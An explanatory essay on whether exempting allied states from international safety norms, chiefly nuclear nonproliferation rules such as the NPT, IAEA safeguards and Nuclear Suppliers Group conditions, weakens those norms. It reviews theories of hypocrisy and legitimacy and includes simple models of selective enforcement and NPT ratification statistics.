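# Exemptions for Allied States and the Credibility of International Safety Norms

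## Exemptions for allies and the rules they depart from

Governments that promote international limits on dangerous technologies sometimes exempt their own partners. The United States has spent more than fifty years persuading other countries to forgo nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check that they have done so. Over the same period, it has accommodated several friendly states on terms it refused to others. Critics think such exemptions stop the limit from holding for other countries, which come to see a rule waived for friends as a tool of the powerful. Defenders reply that most rules survive exceptions, and that an exception can be necessary to keep an important state at least partly within the rules. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, but governments writing rules for advanced artificial intelligence now also have to decide whether to exempt their allies.

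A safety norm is a shared international rule or expectation that limits how states build, spread or use a dangerous technology. An allied exemption is a release from such a norm, or from its enforcement, that a leading state grants or secures for a partner. The partner need not be a formal ally. India, probably the best-known beneficiary, has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States.

### Two kinds of credibility

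People arguing about exemptions often conflate the credibility of a rule with the credibility of the state that promotes it. A rule is credible to the extent that states expect others to comply and expect violators to face consequences. Its promoter is credible to the extent that other governments believe it and follow its lead. A state that breaks a rule it promotes, or excuses another state's breach, may lose support, compliance or influence. This loss, called a hypocrisy cost, can harm the promoter without weakening the rule much.

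Support for the rule against nuclear testing has been broad, at least in words, even though American standing on the subject has been poor. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear test explosions. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 (Gibbons and Herzog, 2021, *Durable institution under fire?*), and President Trump has since threatened to resume testing. Yet when the members of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met to review it in spring 2026, the great majority insisted on keeping language in support of the test ban, over strong American opposition, according to Kimball (2026) in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. Kimball still thinks the norm is at risk, and endorsing conference language commits states to little.

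A buyer can also believe everything the United States tells it and still find a safety standard optional, because another seller does not require it. The United States has long pressed buyers of nuclear technology to accept a stricter form of inspection, the Additional Protocol. But Russia has financed power reactors in Egypt and Belarus, neither of which had accepted the protocol when Gibbons and Herzog wrote.

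Scholars have no settled way to measure the strength of a norm. *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) identifies this problem and proposes to define a norm's strength as the extent of collective expectations around it. On this view, the reaction to a breach matters more than the breach. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) similarly describe decay as a process in which states increasingly question whether a norm is valid at all, non-compliance spreads, and other states eventually stop denouncing violations. Loud protest against an exemption may therefore be a better sign for the rule than indifference.

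### Four forms of exemption

Leading states have released partners from nuclear rules in at least four ways:

- Silence about a breach: successive US administrations have avoided public comment on Israel's nuclear weapons.
- A formal waiver for a named state: in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of nuclear exporters, lifted one of its conditions of sale for India.
- Use of a clause already in the rules: Australia plans to keep the fuel of its future nuclear-powered submarines out of routine inspection under a provision that standard inspection agreements contain.
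- Softer terms in a bilateral deal: the United States had the United Arab Emirates (UAE) renounce uranium enrichment, a process that can yield reactor fuel or bomb material, in 2009, and signed with Vietnam in 2014 without that condition.

Silence about a violation, a written waiver and a clause in the existing rules give other states different grounds for seeking the same treatment. Other states cannot easily cite silence as a precedent, because the parties to it admit nothing. Silence is also the clearest case of selective enforcement, which means punishing some violators of a rule and sparing others for reasons unrelated to the violation. A waiver names its beneficiary, so any other government can ask why it was left out. A clause in the existing rules is formally open to all states, which makes it similar to a criteria-based exemption, one that any state can claim if it meets published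 conditions. However, other states may not see the clause as open if only a rich state with a nuclear-armed patron can use it.

Softer bilateral terms are the one item on the list that may not be an exemption, because they may break no rule. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress, point out that American law has never required a partner to renounce enrichment. A State Department spokesperson called the UAE agreement "the gold standard" in 2010, and President Obama had recommended it as a model for the region. By December 2013 his administration had decided to judge each country individually. Vietnam stated only an intention, in the preamble to its agreement, to buy its fuel on the international market. The United States had therefore released Vietnam from a standard it had promoted, and whether that counts as an exemption depends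 on whether other states had understood the standard as a rule. The US agreement with Saudi Arabia raises the same question.

Two related practices are easy to confuse with allied exemptions. In the first, a leading state exempts itself. The United States, for example, is the largest funder of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system but has not ratified the ban. In the second, the treaty itself treats states unequally. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a condition that only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met and that no other country can now meet. States that ratified the NPT knowingly accepted this privilege, but not an exemption introduced forty years later. The privilege also makes complaints about double standards hard to interpret. India objected to "nuclear apartheid" long before it obtained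 a waiver, and a diplomat who denounces double standards today may be referring to the five nuclear-weapon states, an exempted ally, or both.

### The nuclear rules in outline

The NPT (text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office) is a bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them (Article II) and to accept inspection (Article III). The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass weapons to anyone or help others make them (Article I). In exchange, every member, including the five, keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) and undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI). A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Gibbons and Herzog counted 190 members in 2021. India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons without ever joining,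 and North Korea left in 2003.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses a system of accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, to verify that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 sites. The NPT requires safeguards on all nuclear material in a member's *peaceful* activities. A submarine reactor falls outside this requirement because it is military, though not a weapon, and the clause that Australia means to use exists for such cases.

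Enrichment is the most sensitive step. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors typically need three to five percent, and weapons around ninety. The same machines can enrich uranium to either level, so a country with an enrichment plant for fuel already has much of what it needs to make a bomb. Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel, poses a similar problem.

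The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a method for allocating inspection effort that the agency had by then applied to 45 states. Analysts map each route by which a state could obtain weapons material and estimate how long it would take: two years or less, two to five years, or longer. Inspectors check short routes, and routes through enrichment or reprocessing, more often and more intensively. The agency says this allows it to "differentiate between States without discrimination". Two countries may face very different inspections because of their technical capabilities, their safeguards agreements and the agency's findings about them. These reasons apply regardless of a country's alliances, so they justify the difference in a way that an exemption for an ally cannot be justified.

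Under ordinary safeguards, Kerr and Nikitin explain, inspectors can in practice look only at what a government has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered the extent of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member. The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 by agreeing the model for the Additional Protocol. A state that concludes a protocol gives the agency more information and wider access, so that inspectors can look for undeclared activity. The protocol is voluntary. By September 2026, 160 countries had signed one and 146 had brought it into force. The EU treats the protocol together with ordinary safeguards as the current standard of verification under the NPT, but Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure into a standard, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Gibbons and Herzog report that inspectors have never caught a state with a protocol in force cheating on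 its NPT commitments, which is encouraging, although states with something to hide are also the least likely to sign.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets common conditions for nuclear exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with material and technology it had imported from the United States and Canada for supposedly civilian use. In response, Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, brought the main exporters together. The NSG now has 48 members and makes decisions by consensus. Many states without nuclear weapons disliked the group from the start because they thought it cut into their rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

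Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States must conclude a cooperation agreement, known as a "123 agreement", with another country before it can sell that country reactors or reactor fuel. The agreement must meet nine criteria, including that a partner without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities and obtain American consent before it enriches or reprocesses US-supplied material. The criteria do not require an Additional Protocol, although all of the 25 current partners except Argentina and Brazil have one in force. However, a law for fiscal year 2020 bars the President from sending Congress the required proliferation assessment for a government that is not implementing a protocol. The bar lifts 90 days after the President reports that the agreement would serve US security and would not contribute to proliferation.

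The Atomic Energy Act allows exemptions but makes them harder to obtain than ordinary agreements. A President may waive any of the nine criteria after determining that applying it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American nonproliferation aims or would otherwise jeopardise national defence. An ordinary agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a law to stop it, but an exempted one takes effect only if Congress passes a law to approve it. Kerr and Nikitin class every agreement now in force as non-exempt. Congress passed a separate statute for India.

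### What would count as damage

If exemptions weaken a safety norm, the effect should appear in how other states behave. Withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most serious sign but the least useful as evidence, because it has happened only once in more than fifty years. The next most serious sign is a new weapons programme. Over thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine now have them. But states start these programmes in secret and mostly because they fear their neighbours, so it is hard to link a programme to another state's exemption, even decades later.

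Refusal of stricter inspections is more common and easier to count. Gibbons and Herzog listed Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela among the notable holdouts from the Additional Protocol in 2021. The number of states with a protocol in force has kept rising, from 144 in June 2025 to 146 a year later. This offers little reassurance, because a protocol is legally binding once in force, so the total is unlikely to fall whatever governments feel about double standards. Any damage would show among the states that have not joined, especially the few with serious nuclear plans.

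A copycat exemption, in which another supplier grants its own partner a similar release, is the most specific sign, because the copier has good reason to cite the precedent. But the copier may have wanted the sale all along and used the precedent as an excuse. The last signs are lost votes and blocked agreements. The NPT's review conferences work by consensus, and the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

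### The missing comparison

To read any of these signs as damage from an exemption, one has to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Nor can anybody say how much any single exemption contributed to the failures of the 2022 and 2026 conferences. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the Iran conflict as the primary cause of the 2026 failure, because the parties could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's breaches of its obligations. Kimball attributes more of the failure to the United States, which insisted on including language about Iran and leaving out any condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian facilities under safeguards. On his account, a leading state was shielding itself and a partner from criticism, which is closely related to allied exemptions. But Russia was also disputing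 text on North Korea, disputes about an occupied Ukrainian power plant remained unresolved, and the five nuclear powers were removing commitments to disarm. Chatham House thinks the conference might have failed over something else if it had not failed over Iran. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia alone blocked agreement.

Leading states also choose whom to exempt. They tend to exempt partners they badly need, often ones that would have gone ahead without an exemption, and they presumably withhold exemptions that they expect would make the rule collapse. The recorded exemptions should therefore look less harmful than exemptions granted at random would. But great powers court partners hardest in periods of rivalry, when the rules are under strain for other reasons, and this makes exemptions look more harmful than they are. Gibbons and Herzog attribute much of the NPT's present strain to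 the shift of power towards China and Russia, which would have happened even without favours to allies. It is unclear which bias is larger.

The hardest open question is why the NPT has worked at all. One explanation is pressure from the superpowers. South Korea, for example, ratified in 1975 after Washington threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts if it didn't. Other explanations are the wish for technology, which helped bring Indonesia in, and security guarantees, which eased Japan's ratification in 1976. Gibbons and Herzog accept that these factors mattered but argue that fairness also supports the treaty, because states comply more readily with rules they regard as just. The explanations differ on how much harm an exemption does. If members comply mainly because of pressure and inducements, a leading state can excuse a friend with little harm to the treaty as long as it keeps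 up the pressure on everyone else. If they comply because the bargain looks fair, every exemption weakens their reason to comply.

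## Why double standards might weaken a norm, and why they might not

States can have reasons besides pressure and fairness for keeping a rule, and an exemption for an ally affects each reason differently. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, lists three: a state may fear punishment, see compliance as in its own interest, or believe that it ought to obey, a belief that can become habit. Many scholars would add reputation. Theory alone cannot show which reason sustains a safety norm, but it can show how an exemption would have to affect each one to weaken the norm.

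### What an exemption does to the reasons for complying

Some states give up a weapon because their rivals give it up too. An exemption matters to such a state if it helps a rival to arm, so an exemption for India changes Pakistan's calculation but barely affects Chile's. The damage comes from the rival's added capability and has little to do with inconsistency. The damage can still spread, because a neighbour that arms in response gives its own neighbours a reason to do the same. Hurd thinks that any order resting mainly on self-interest is fragile, since its members keep recalculating and will leave as soon as they find a better option.

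A state that fears punishment, in Hurd's account, weighs the benefit of breaking a rule against the severity of the punishment multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret enrichment plant is worth 10 to a government, that sanctions would be a penalty of 40, and that the government puts the chance of sanctions at one half. The expected penalty is 20, so the government complies. Washington then excuses a partner for the same conduct. The government is also on good terms with Washington and now sees a 60 percent chance that it would be excused too. Its expected penalty falls to 8, and the plant is worth building. An adversary of the United States would put its own chance of being excused at zero and go on complying. On this reasoning, exemptions tempt friends more than enemies, which is not what one would expect from most complaints about double standards. Game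 theorists have built fuller models of selective enforcement from this kind of calculation.

A state may also comply to protect its reputation, because a record of kept promises helps it get other deals. If the leading state treats a partner's bomb as respectable, owning one does less damage to a state's reputation. The leading state also risks its own reputation for enforcement, though perhaps not by much. Polansky (2024), in *Hypocrisy Is Not a Real Problem in World Politics*, relies on the political scientist Daryl Press, who argues that governments judge one another by present interests and material capabilities far more than by past behaviour. Polansky concedes that governments cannot be certain of each other's intentions and so must give the past some weight.

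Hurd defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or an institution. The belief can come from the rule's content, the procedure that produced it, or its source. An exemption can undermine any of these, because some states must now do more than others, a few governments may have settled the matter among themselves, and the state promoting the rule looks self-serving. The rule can lose legitimacy even among states that have no quarrel with the exempted partner and do not want the technology. Enforcement also becomes harder, because states that no longer feel obliged to comply need more monitoring and more threats.

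Hurd doubts that believing an institution is legitimate is the same as believing it is just. Nearly every state has joined the NPT even though it privileges the five nuclear-weapon states. An exemption could therefore seem unfair to almost everybody, and they could still consider the treaty legitimate.

Double standards are least likely to weaken a norm that states follow out of habit. Once a state has internalised a rule, it complies without thinking and deliberates only when it considers a breach. Officials in most countries presumably never ask whether to build nuclear weapons. An exemption for a distant ally would change that only if it reopened the question at home, for instance if politicians began to ask why their country abstains when others need not.

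All of these reasons lead to the same behaviour, so a high rate of compliance cannot show which one explains it. Hurd suggests looking instead at the excuses governments give when they break a rule, and at whether others defend an institution in trouble. Neither test is conclusive, because excuses may be insincere and defenders may be acting under threat or for gain.

### The case that hypocrisy is costly

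Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asks why a state with overwhelming power so often fails to get its way. She argues that such a state must make its power legitimate to use it effectively. Only other states can grant legitimacy, so some of the power passes to them. The leading state also builds its power into institutions and laws, which then develop in ways it finds hard to control. Sooner or later its interests conflict with the principles it has proclaimed, which gives it an incentive to be hypocritical. Finnemore argues that judicious hypocrisy lets a leading state combine ideals with interests, but that unrestrained hypocrisy erodes deference both to that state and to the values it has invoked.

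Her claim thus covers the credibility of both the rule and its promoter. It is difficult to apply to exemptions because it is hard to say beforehand how many are judicious. The theory would fit a norm that collapsed after the second exemption just as well as one that collapsed after the fourth.

Finnemore and the political scientist Henry Farrell later explained why hypocrisy had done the United States little harm for so long, and why they expected the harm to grow. Their essay "The End of Hypocrisy", which Farrell (2013) reproduced in the blog post *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, appeared after Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden had leaked large numbers of classified American documents. It lists the tacit acceptance of Israel's nuclear weapons and the nuclear deal with India among the hypocrisies that Washington had got away with. Other governments tolerated these because they benefited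 from the order that the United States maintained, feared retaliation, and worried that public criticism would make Washington openly selfish. Allies therefore complained in private, while adversaries complained in public, though few of them could claim to behave better.

On this account, the leaks did harm even though they told informed people little that was new. They supplied documents that nobody could plausibly deny, which made it harder for allies to ignore American conduct and easier for adversaries to justify their own. In the main example, Chinese officials knew that the United States was hacking them while it condemned Chinese hacking, but they kept quiet to protect the relationship. After Snowden, silence would have looked like weakness, so they openly attacked American hypocrisy. Farrell and Finnemore concluded that this had forced Washington to abandon its campaign of naming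 and shaming. Their conclusion was soon contradicted when, in May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies.

The mechanism could still operate for exemptions. Most governments already believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, so they would learn nothing from an official American document confirming it, but they would have to respond or be seen not responding. India's waiver was public from the first day, so there was no pretence to expose. The theory does not settle whether publicity made the waiver more harmful, because an announced exception sets a precedent but also comes with reasons and conditions that other states can examine.

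Polansky objects that writers on this subject assume hypocrisy does harm without showing that it does. He says Finnemore does not trace any loss to other states' perception of hypocrisy. If the harm were real, he argues, it should eventually appear as damage to a country's economy or security, and he finds it telling that so many of the arguments predict such damage rather than document past cases. He also doubts that governments care about fairness as such. Many non-aligned states denounced the British, French and Israeli invasion of Egypt in 1956 but said almost nothing about the Soviet invasion of Hungary at the same time. He thinks states resent favours to others mainly because they want the favours themselves.

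Polansky's demand for evidence is reasonable, but it concerns the hypocritical state's own security and wealth. A leading state could suffer no measurable loss of either while a safety norm weakened. If states do resent favours mainly out of envy, an exemption should lead to requests for more exemptions, which would weaken the norm.

### The case that norms survive it

In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) examines the norm of sovereignty, under which outsiders should not interfere in a state's internal affairs. He finds that every major peace settlement from Westphalia in 1648 to Dayton in 1995 breached this norm, yet it survived. Krasner calls this organized hypocrisy, in which actors say one thing and do another. It happens because leaders endorse norms that conflict with each other, such as human rights and non-intervention, and because interests usually prevail over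 principles, while no authority above states can make their conduct match the norm.

Some breaches provoke no complaint. Members of the European Union cannot independently make agreements in many fields, yet nobody disputes that they are sovereign states. The Belfer Center's *Recognition organized hypocrisy once again* says this is because no party has anything to gain from a challenge. By extension, an exemption should cause trouble only where some government can gain from challenging it.

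This may not apply to dangerous technology, for two reasons. First, Krasner himself describes the sovereignty norm as "both enduring and flimsy", and a flimsy norm may be no use for safety. One example is the responsibility to protect, the principle that states should act against mass atrocities. Millar (2024), in *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*, notes that it remains an ostensibly live commitment although governments have failed to invoke it in many cases of mass atrocity. Second, a state can recover its independence after an intervention, but states rarely give up a nuclear bomb once they have built one.

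The other reason is that some of the rules in Krasner's own history did not last. After the First World War, the victors imposed treaties protecting minorities on the new and weak states of central and eastern Europe, but accepted no matching duties toward the Irish under British rule or Black people in the United States. The new states later repudiated the treaties. Krasner says they did so after it had become clear that no one, including the great powers and the League of Nations, was able or willing to enforce the terms. Weak enforcement would probably have been enough by itself to end the treaties. The double standard may have made repudiation easier to justify, but it is unclear from this case whether it did more than that.

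Another defence is that a hypocrite still affirms the rule. Matias Spektor, a Brazilian scholar of international relations, made this argument in an essay on the upside of Western hypocrisy. A government that makes excuses concedes that the principle matters, and critics can then hold it to its word. He thinks such criticism helped end the slave trade and curb weapons of mass destruction. But he also thinks hypocrisy makes the American-led order harder to sustain, because a leader without legitimacy has to coerce, and that it can lead other countries to refuse cooperation that would have benefited them.

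One of his examples of retaliation supports the defence better than the complaint. He says many NPT members were angry that the United States called for disarmament while modernising its own arsenal, and they responded to this double standard by adopting a stricter rule, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans such weapons outright. However, the United States was exempting itself in that case, and states might respond differently to an exemption for an ally.

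Millar agrees that an accusation of hypocrisy reaffirms the principle behind it, but considers this a limitation. In 2022 an Iranian spokesperson answered American criticism of a crackdown on protesters by pointing to the human rights record of the United States. In doing so, he appealed to a standard Iran had opposed in the past. Millar also argues that such accusations shift attention from the harm done to whether the accused is consistent.

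Her second point matters for exemptions because a leading state can restore consistency either by withdrawing the exemption or by extending it to the critic. A government that asks for the rule to cover Israel as well affirms the rule, but one that asks for the same latitude as Israel does not, although both accuse Washington of hypocrisy in nearly the same words. Spektor's account of India shows how easily a critic can move from one position to the other. India protested for decades that the United States would not lead the world towards disarmament, but stopped once it had secured its own nuclear agreement.

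### Hypocrisy compared with open cynicism

In *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner describes two American exemptions from the norm against annexation. In 2019 the United States became the only foreign country to recognise Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights, and in 2020 the only one to recognise Morocco's annexation of Western Sahara. He thinks these decisions undercut the best legal argument for supporting Ukraine. When a senator asked how the Golan differed from Crimea, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo replied that there was a legal doctrine on this but no time to explain it. A State Department spokeswoman then repeated that no country may change another's borders by force.

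Despite this record, Drezner believes that Farrell and Finnemore exaggerated the damage from the leaks. American politicians can admit past errors and promise to improve, and foreigners notice when the American public disapproves of its government's double standards. He also thinks there are worse things in world politics than hypocrisy. His subtitle refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to conceal it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true. If this distinction is applied to norms, a hypocrite still has to keep track of the rule and find excuses under it, while a cynic openly claims to be exempt.

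Writers who disagree about how much harm hypocrisy does mostly agree that openly abandoning principles would be worse. Farrell and Finnemore considered whether Washington should drop its principled language and openly pursue its interests, as they thought China and Russia did. They rejected the idea because they expected other states to do the same and cooperation to break down. In a later article, *Hypocrisy is a useful tool in foreign affairs*, Farrell called hypocrisy a "useful middle course" and described how presidents used to pretend not to know about the misconduct of key allies. Spektor expects weaker states to suffer most in a world where great powers no longer bother to justify themselves.

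If they are right, how a leading state justifies an exemption matters as well as what the exemption allows. The state gives others a standard to hold it to if it argues for an exception within the terms of the rule, but not if it says it is exempting its friends because they are its friends.

The annexation cases do not show how much other governments minded. Drezner cites conversations that Daniel Hamilton and Angela Stent held with prominent people in seven countries that took no side in the Ukraine war. Hamilton and Stent heard much resentment of the West, but the complaints Drezner quotes are about neglect of poorer countries' problems and being treated as a pawn. None mentions the Golan or Western Sahara. Polansky likewise sees little evidence that anger at hypocrisy decided any country's policy on the war.

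### Whether a hypocrite loses the right to complain

A government accused of breaking a rule often replies that its accuser has no right to criticize. Many moral philosophers take this reply seriously. On a common view, blaming somebody means treating both parties as answerable to the same standard, so people who blame others for what they excuse in themselves lose the standing to blame. Other philosophers doubt that such standing exists. A state that exempts an ally is excusing a friend rather than itself, and it is not obvious that this counts as hypocrisy. In *Waving the Banner of Democracy*, an essay on democracies that impose sanctions on autocracies, Nili (2024) sees no problem in treating hypocrisy and double standards as one charge, while Cécile Fabre, whose work he discusses, distinguishes them.

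Nili asks why hypocrisy, which seems to be a fault of character, should change anyone's view of what the hypocrite does. If sanctions on a government that is building a bomb are justified, they seem justified whoever imposes them. He also asks why people still feel the force of a charge of hypocrisy when they can see that it is a deflection, a reaction that survey experiments have since examined. Finally, he asks why the charge keeps some force even when the accused admits to the same fault. That persistence counts against Drezner's hope that admitting mistakes limits the damage. Spektor asks that the accused government also say what it will do to comply.

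A rule remains valid even if hypocritical states lose their standing to complain about violations. Suppose the United States forfeits its right to complain about secret enrichment in one country because it has excused an ally. That country's obligations under the NPT do not change, and a government with a more consistent record can still hold it to them. The loss of standing matters in practice when the states able to punish a violation are also the ones that grant exemptions, because the other states may have no sanctions to impose.

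Treaties complicate this answer because their members exchanged promises. A state that accepted inspections in return for access to nuclear trade is complaining about the terms of that exchange when it objects that a country outside the treaty now gets the trade without accepting the same inspections. Unlike a burglar who points at other burglars, it is not changing the subject. The complaint does not release the state from its promise, but it concerns the bargain itself as well as the character of the United States.

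### Predictions that evidence could check

The reasons for complying imply different reactions to the same exemption.

| If states comply mainly because of | First to react | How fast | Most harmful exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' restraint | Rivals of the exempted partner | As soon as they detect new capability | Any that adds capability, open or hidden |
| Fear of punishment | Friends of the leading state who hope for the same favour | When they next consider a forbidden programme | One that these friends know about |
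| Reputation | States bargaining with the leading state | At the next negotiation | An open one, or a hidden one that leaks |
| Legitimacy | States with no stake in the partner, especially those that gave up the most | Over years, as cases accumulate | One that leaks, or an open one without reasons |
| Habit | Almost nobody | Only after a public debate at home | An open and much-debated one |

Krasner and Polansky would expect governments that benefit from complaining to do so quickly and loudly, with little change in what any state does. Researchers cannot distinguish this from a loss of legitimacy by looking at votes and speeches, because both produce angry speeches. They can distinguish the two by looking at conduct, if the state that changes course is harmed by doing so and did not already want the technology. It proves very little if a government with old plans for enrichment starts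 citing a precedent. The sceptics would find it much harder to explain why a government without such plans stopped accepting stricter inspections.

Complainants' demands can also help distinguish these explanations. If hypocrisy sustains a rule, we would expect them mostly to demand that the leading state apply it to everyone. If exemptions spread through envy or lower expected penalties, they would instead ask for exemptions of their own, and friends of the leading state would ask first.

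Hidden exemptions are harder to test, because an exemption that stays secret provokes no reaction. Farrell and Finnemore's argument implies that governments will react when documents confirm the exemption, even if experts have known of it for years. If governments barely react, and the partner's rivals had responded to its weapons long before the disclosure, then the partner's capability mattered more than the double standard.

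## Models of selective enforcement and the statistics that test them

A government that sees an American ally escape punishment for breaking a rule may revise its estimates of how many other states will follow the rule and how likely violators are to be punished. A small model with invented numbers shows how differently these two estimates can affect compliance.

### Ten states and one exemption

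Suppose ten states have signed a ban on some weapon. Complying costs State 1 one unit, State 2 two units, and so on up to State 10, which pays ten. Complying is worth more to each state the more the others do it: 8 units if all nine others comply, and proportionally less if fewer do. A state that breaks the ban also expects a sanction, *s*. Each state therefore complies if

cost ≤ 8 × (share of the other nine that comply) + *s*

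With *s* = 3, all ten comply. Even State 10 compares a cost of 10 with 8 + 3 = 11.

Now the leading state exempts State 10, which builds the weapon. Each remaining state sees eight of the other nine complying, so compliance is worth 8 × 8/9, or 7.11, before sanctions. The expected sanction of 3 raises this to 10.11, which exceeds State 9's cost of 9, so State 9 still complies. The other remaining states have lower costs and also comply. The result is the same for any expected sanction of 2 or more.

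But suppose the exemption leads the other states to expect a sanction of only 1. State 9 then leaves, which lowers the value of complying for State 8, which also leaves, and so on:

| State deciding (its cost) | Others complying | Value of their compliance | Plus *s* = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 of 9 | 7.11 | 8.11 | Leaves |
| 8 | 7 of 9 | 6.22 | 7.22 | Leaves |
| 7 | 6 of 9 | 5.33 | 6.33 | Leaves |
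| 6 | 5 of 9 | 4.44 | 5.44 | Leaves |
| 5 | 4 of 9 | 3.56 | 4.56 | Leaves |
| 4 | 3 of 9 | 2.67 | 3.67 | Leaves |
| 3 | 2 of 9 | 1.78 | 2.78 | Leaves |
| 2 | 1 of 9 | 0.89 | 1.89 | Leaves |
| 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 | 1 | Stays |

State 10 has the same weapon in both versions, so the exemption damages the ban only by changing what the other states expect to happen to violators. If the expected sanction had been 1 without any exemption, the ban would still have collapsed, because State 10 would have left by choice and the rest would have followed.

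How many states leave depends on the assumptions. If the expected sanction drops only to 1.5, States 1 to 5 still comply. If only State 9 expects leniency, perhaps because it is another close ally of the leading state, it leaves and the other eight stay.

The choice of which state to exempt also matters. Suppose every state expects a sanction of 2.5 throughout. Exempting State 10 then causes no other state to abandon the ban. Exempting State 1, which could have complied easily, also causes States 7 to 10 to stop complying, because they were complying only on condition that nearly every other state did. Leading states mostly exempt partners whose compliance is hard to secure, which does less harm in this model.

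The model treats every state as equally important to every other, but real governments pay more attention to their neighbours. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked states under what conditions they would give up the right to develop nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied would give it up only if their neighbours did too (Kaplow 2014, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*).

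### Favours that buy compliance

Leading states also reward partners for complying, and such a reward can look like an exemption. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the NPT as a contract the nuclear powers offer to all other countries. In the model, each country has one local rival, and the more intense the rivalry, the more the country loses by giving up the bomb. The nuclear powers can reward countries for joining, punish those that stay out, and punish members they catch cheating.

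A country accepts the contract if the reward at least equals the intensity of its rivalry minus both what it would have spent on building weapons and the penalty for staying out. If these are 10, 3 and 2 (again invented numbers), the nuclear powers must offer a reward of at least 5. If they stop punishing outsiders, the reward for the same country must rise to 7. Leniency towards one outsider therefore raises the reward needed for every country that expects the same leniency.

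The nuclear powers can deliver rewards through one treaty or through separate deals. A treaty saves on bargaining but gives every member the same terms, so the nuclear powers overpay countries that would have settled for less. A separate deal takes more bargaining but pays a country only what it needs. Verdier shows that when bargaining is neither very cheap nor very expensive, the nuclear powers do best to sort countries by their rivalries:

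- Countries with weak rivalries join on the treaty's terms alone. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco were among those that ratified quickly.
- Countries with middling rivalries get something extra, often a security guarantee, and sometimes a threat as well. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country.
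- Countries with intense rivalries stay out, and the nuclear powers punish them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

A security guarantee thus rewards compliance. An exempted partner does not fit the model, because its rivalry places it among the outsiders but it is not punished as they are. The model also assumes that everyone believes the nuclear powers' threats. It can show the harm general leniency would do, but not how one exemption would change what other countries believe.

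Verdier tested parts of the model on the dates when countries ratified the NPT, using up to 157 countries and 151 ratifications. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor speeds up or slows down ratification among countries that have not yet ratified. A country in a long-running rivalry ratified at a rate 41 percent lower than a similar country without one. A defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union raised the rate by 71 percent. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a weapons programme, took longer to ratify.

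The effect of guarantees became statistically significant only after he controlled separately for the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American states. Its members ratified slowly despite their guarantee. He has no ready explanation for this beyond a "love-hate relation" between the region and Washington. An effect found only outside Latin America supports the theory less well than the figure of 71 percent suggests, although it is reasonable to set aside an unusual region.

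Verdier found that the total number of ratifications had either no clear effect on whether other countries joined or a slightly negative one. Ratification by a country's neighbours did speed up its own, although the statistical evidence is weak. One of his historical examples fits this pattern. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. If most governments think this way, exempting a distant country will do little damage by reducing the number of compliers, and any wider damage would have to come from changed expectations of punishment.

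One period in the ratification data resembles a test of this. Between 1977 and 1991, countries ratified at about half the rate of earlier and later years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years, and its members quarrelled over the sale of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Inspections remained so weak that Iraq could hide a weapons programme with seven thousand employees. The United States also excused its partners. The Carter administration exempted India from sanctions, and the Reagan administration gave Pakistan full military aid, which the Bush administration cut off in 1990.

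The slump is consistent with exemptions discouraging other countries from joining, but Verdier's variable only marks the years, so it cannot separate the treatment of India and Pakistan from the divided suppliers, the weak inspections, or anything else that happened in the period. The countries most eager to join had presumably done so by 1977, and the recovery after 1991 coincided with the end of the Cold War and the creation of new states from the Soviet Union.

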